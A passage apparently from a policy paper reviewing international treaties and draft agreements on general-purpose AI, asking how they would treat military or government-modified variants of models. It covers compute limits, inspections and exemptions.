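Existing treaties and drafts barely cover variants. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's convention as the only binding international treaty on AI and finds no risk threshold for general-purpose models in it. The convention therefore provides no basis for a rule on modified versions of such models. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements by their enforcement measures. These include inspectors, satellite surveillance, licences and rerunning declared training, but no procedure for deciding whether a modified model is new or military. They assess only technical feasibility and set aside disputes over sovereignty, which are the main obstacle to inspecting government variants.

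*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because the two are the same technology in different settings. The weights of variants (a) and (b) are indeed the same as the civilian ones. But the sequence applies the development duties to both military and civilian AI and uses the setting only to decide which use duties to lift, so it does not have to separate the technologies. The objection has more force against the declaration of purpose.

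*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that arms control for AI in general is likely to fail. According to the paper, military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable, and because both will be widespread, inspections are likely to expose secrets. But it argues that states could control the development of superintelligence, which would be easier to distinguish from most civilian work. This supports placing the heaviest duties on large training runs and asking for less information about use.

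*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes compute limits for military systems only, which is the opposite of an exemption. Under such limits, governments would want their variants labeled civilian. The first two paragraphs of the model clause would still work because they apply regardless of the label, and drafters would rewrite the third to add duties. The proposal depends on a hypothesis that compute correlates more closely with risk in military systems than in general ones. Variant (e) is a counterexample because it uses far less compute than variant (d) but has a more direct part in killing.

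The draft by Scher and colleagues covers derivative models most fully. Its training limits also apply to armed forces, so classifying a variant as military would not exempt it from them. The draft offers other states more assurance than the sequence, which relies on each government to test its own models and report honestly. But few intelligence agencies would accept the foreign inspectors the draft requires, so states are more likely to sign a treaty based on the sequence.
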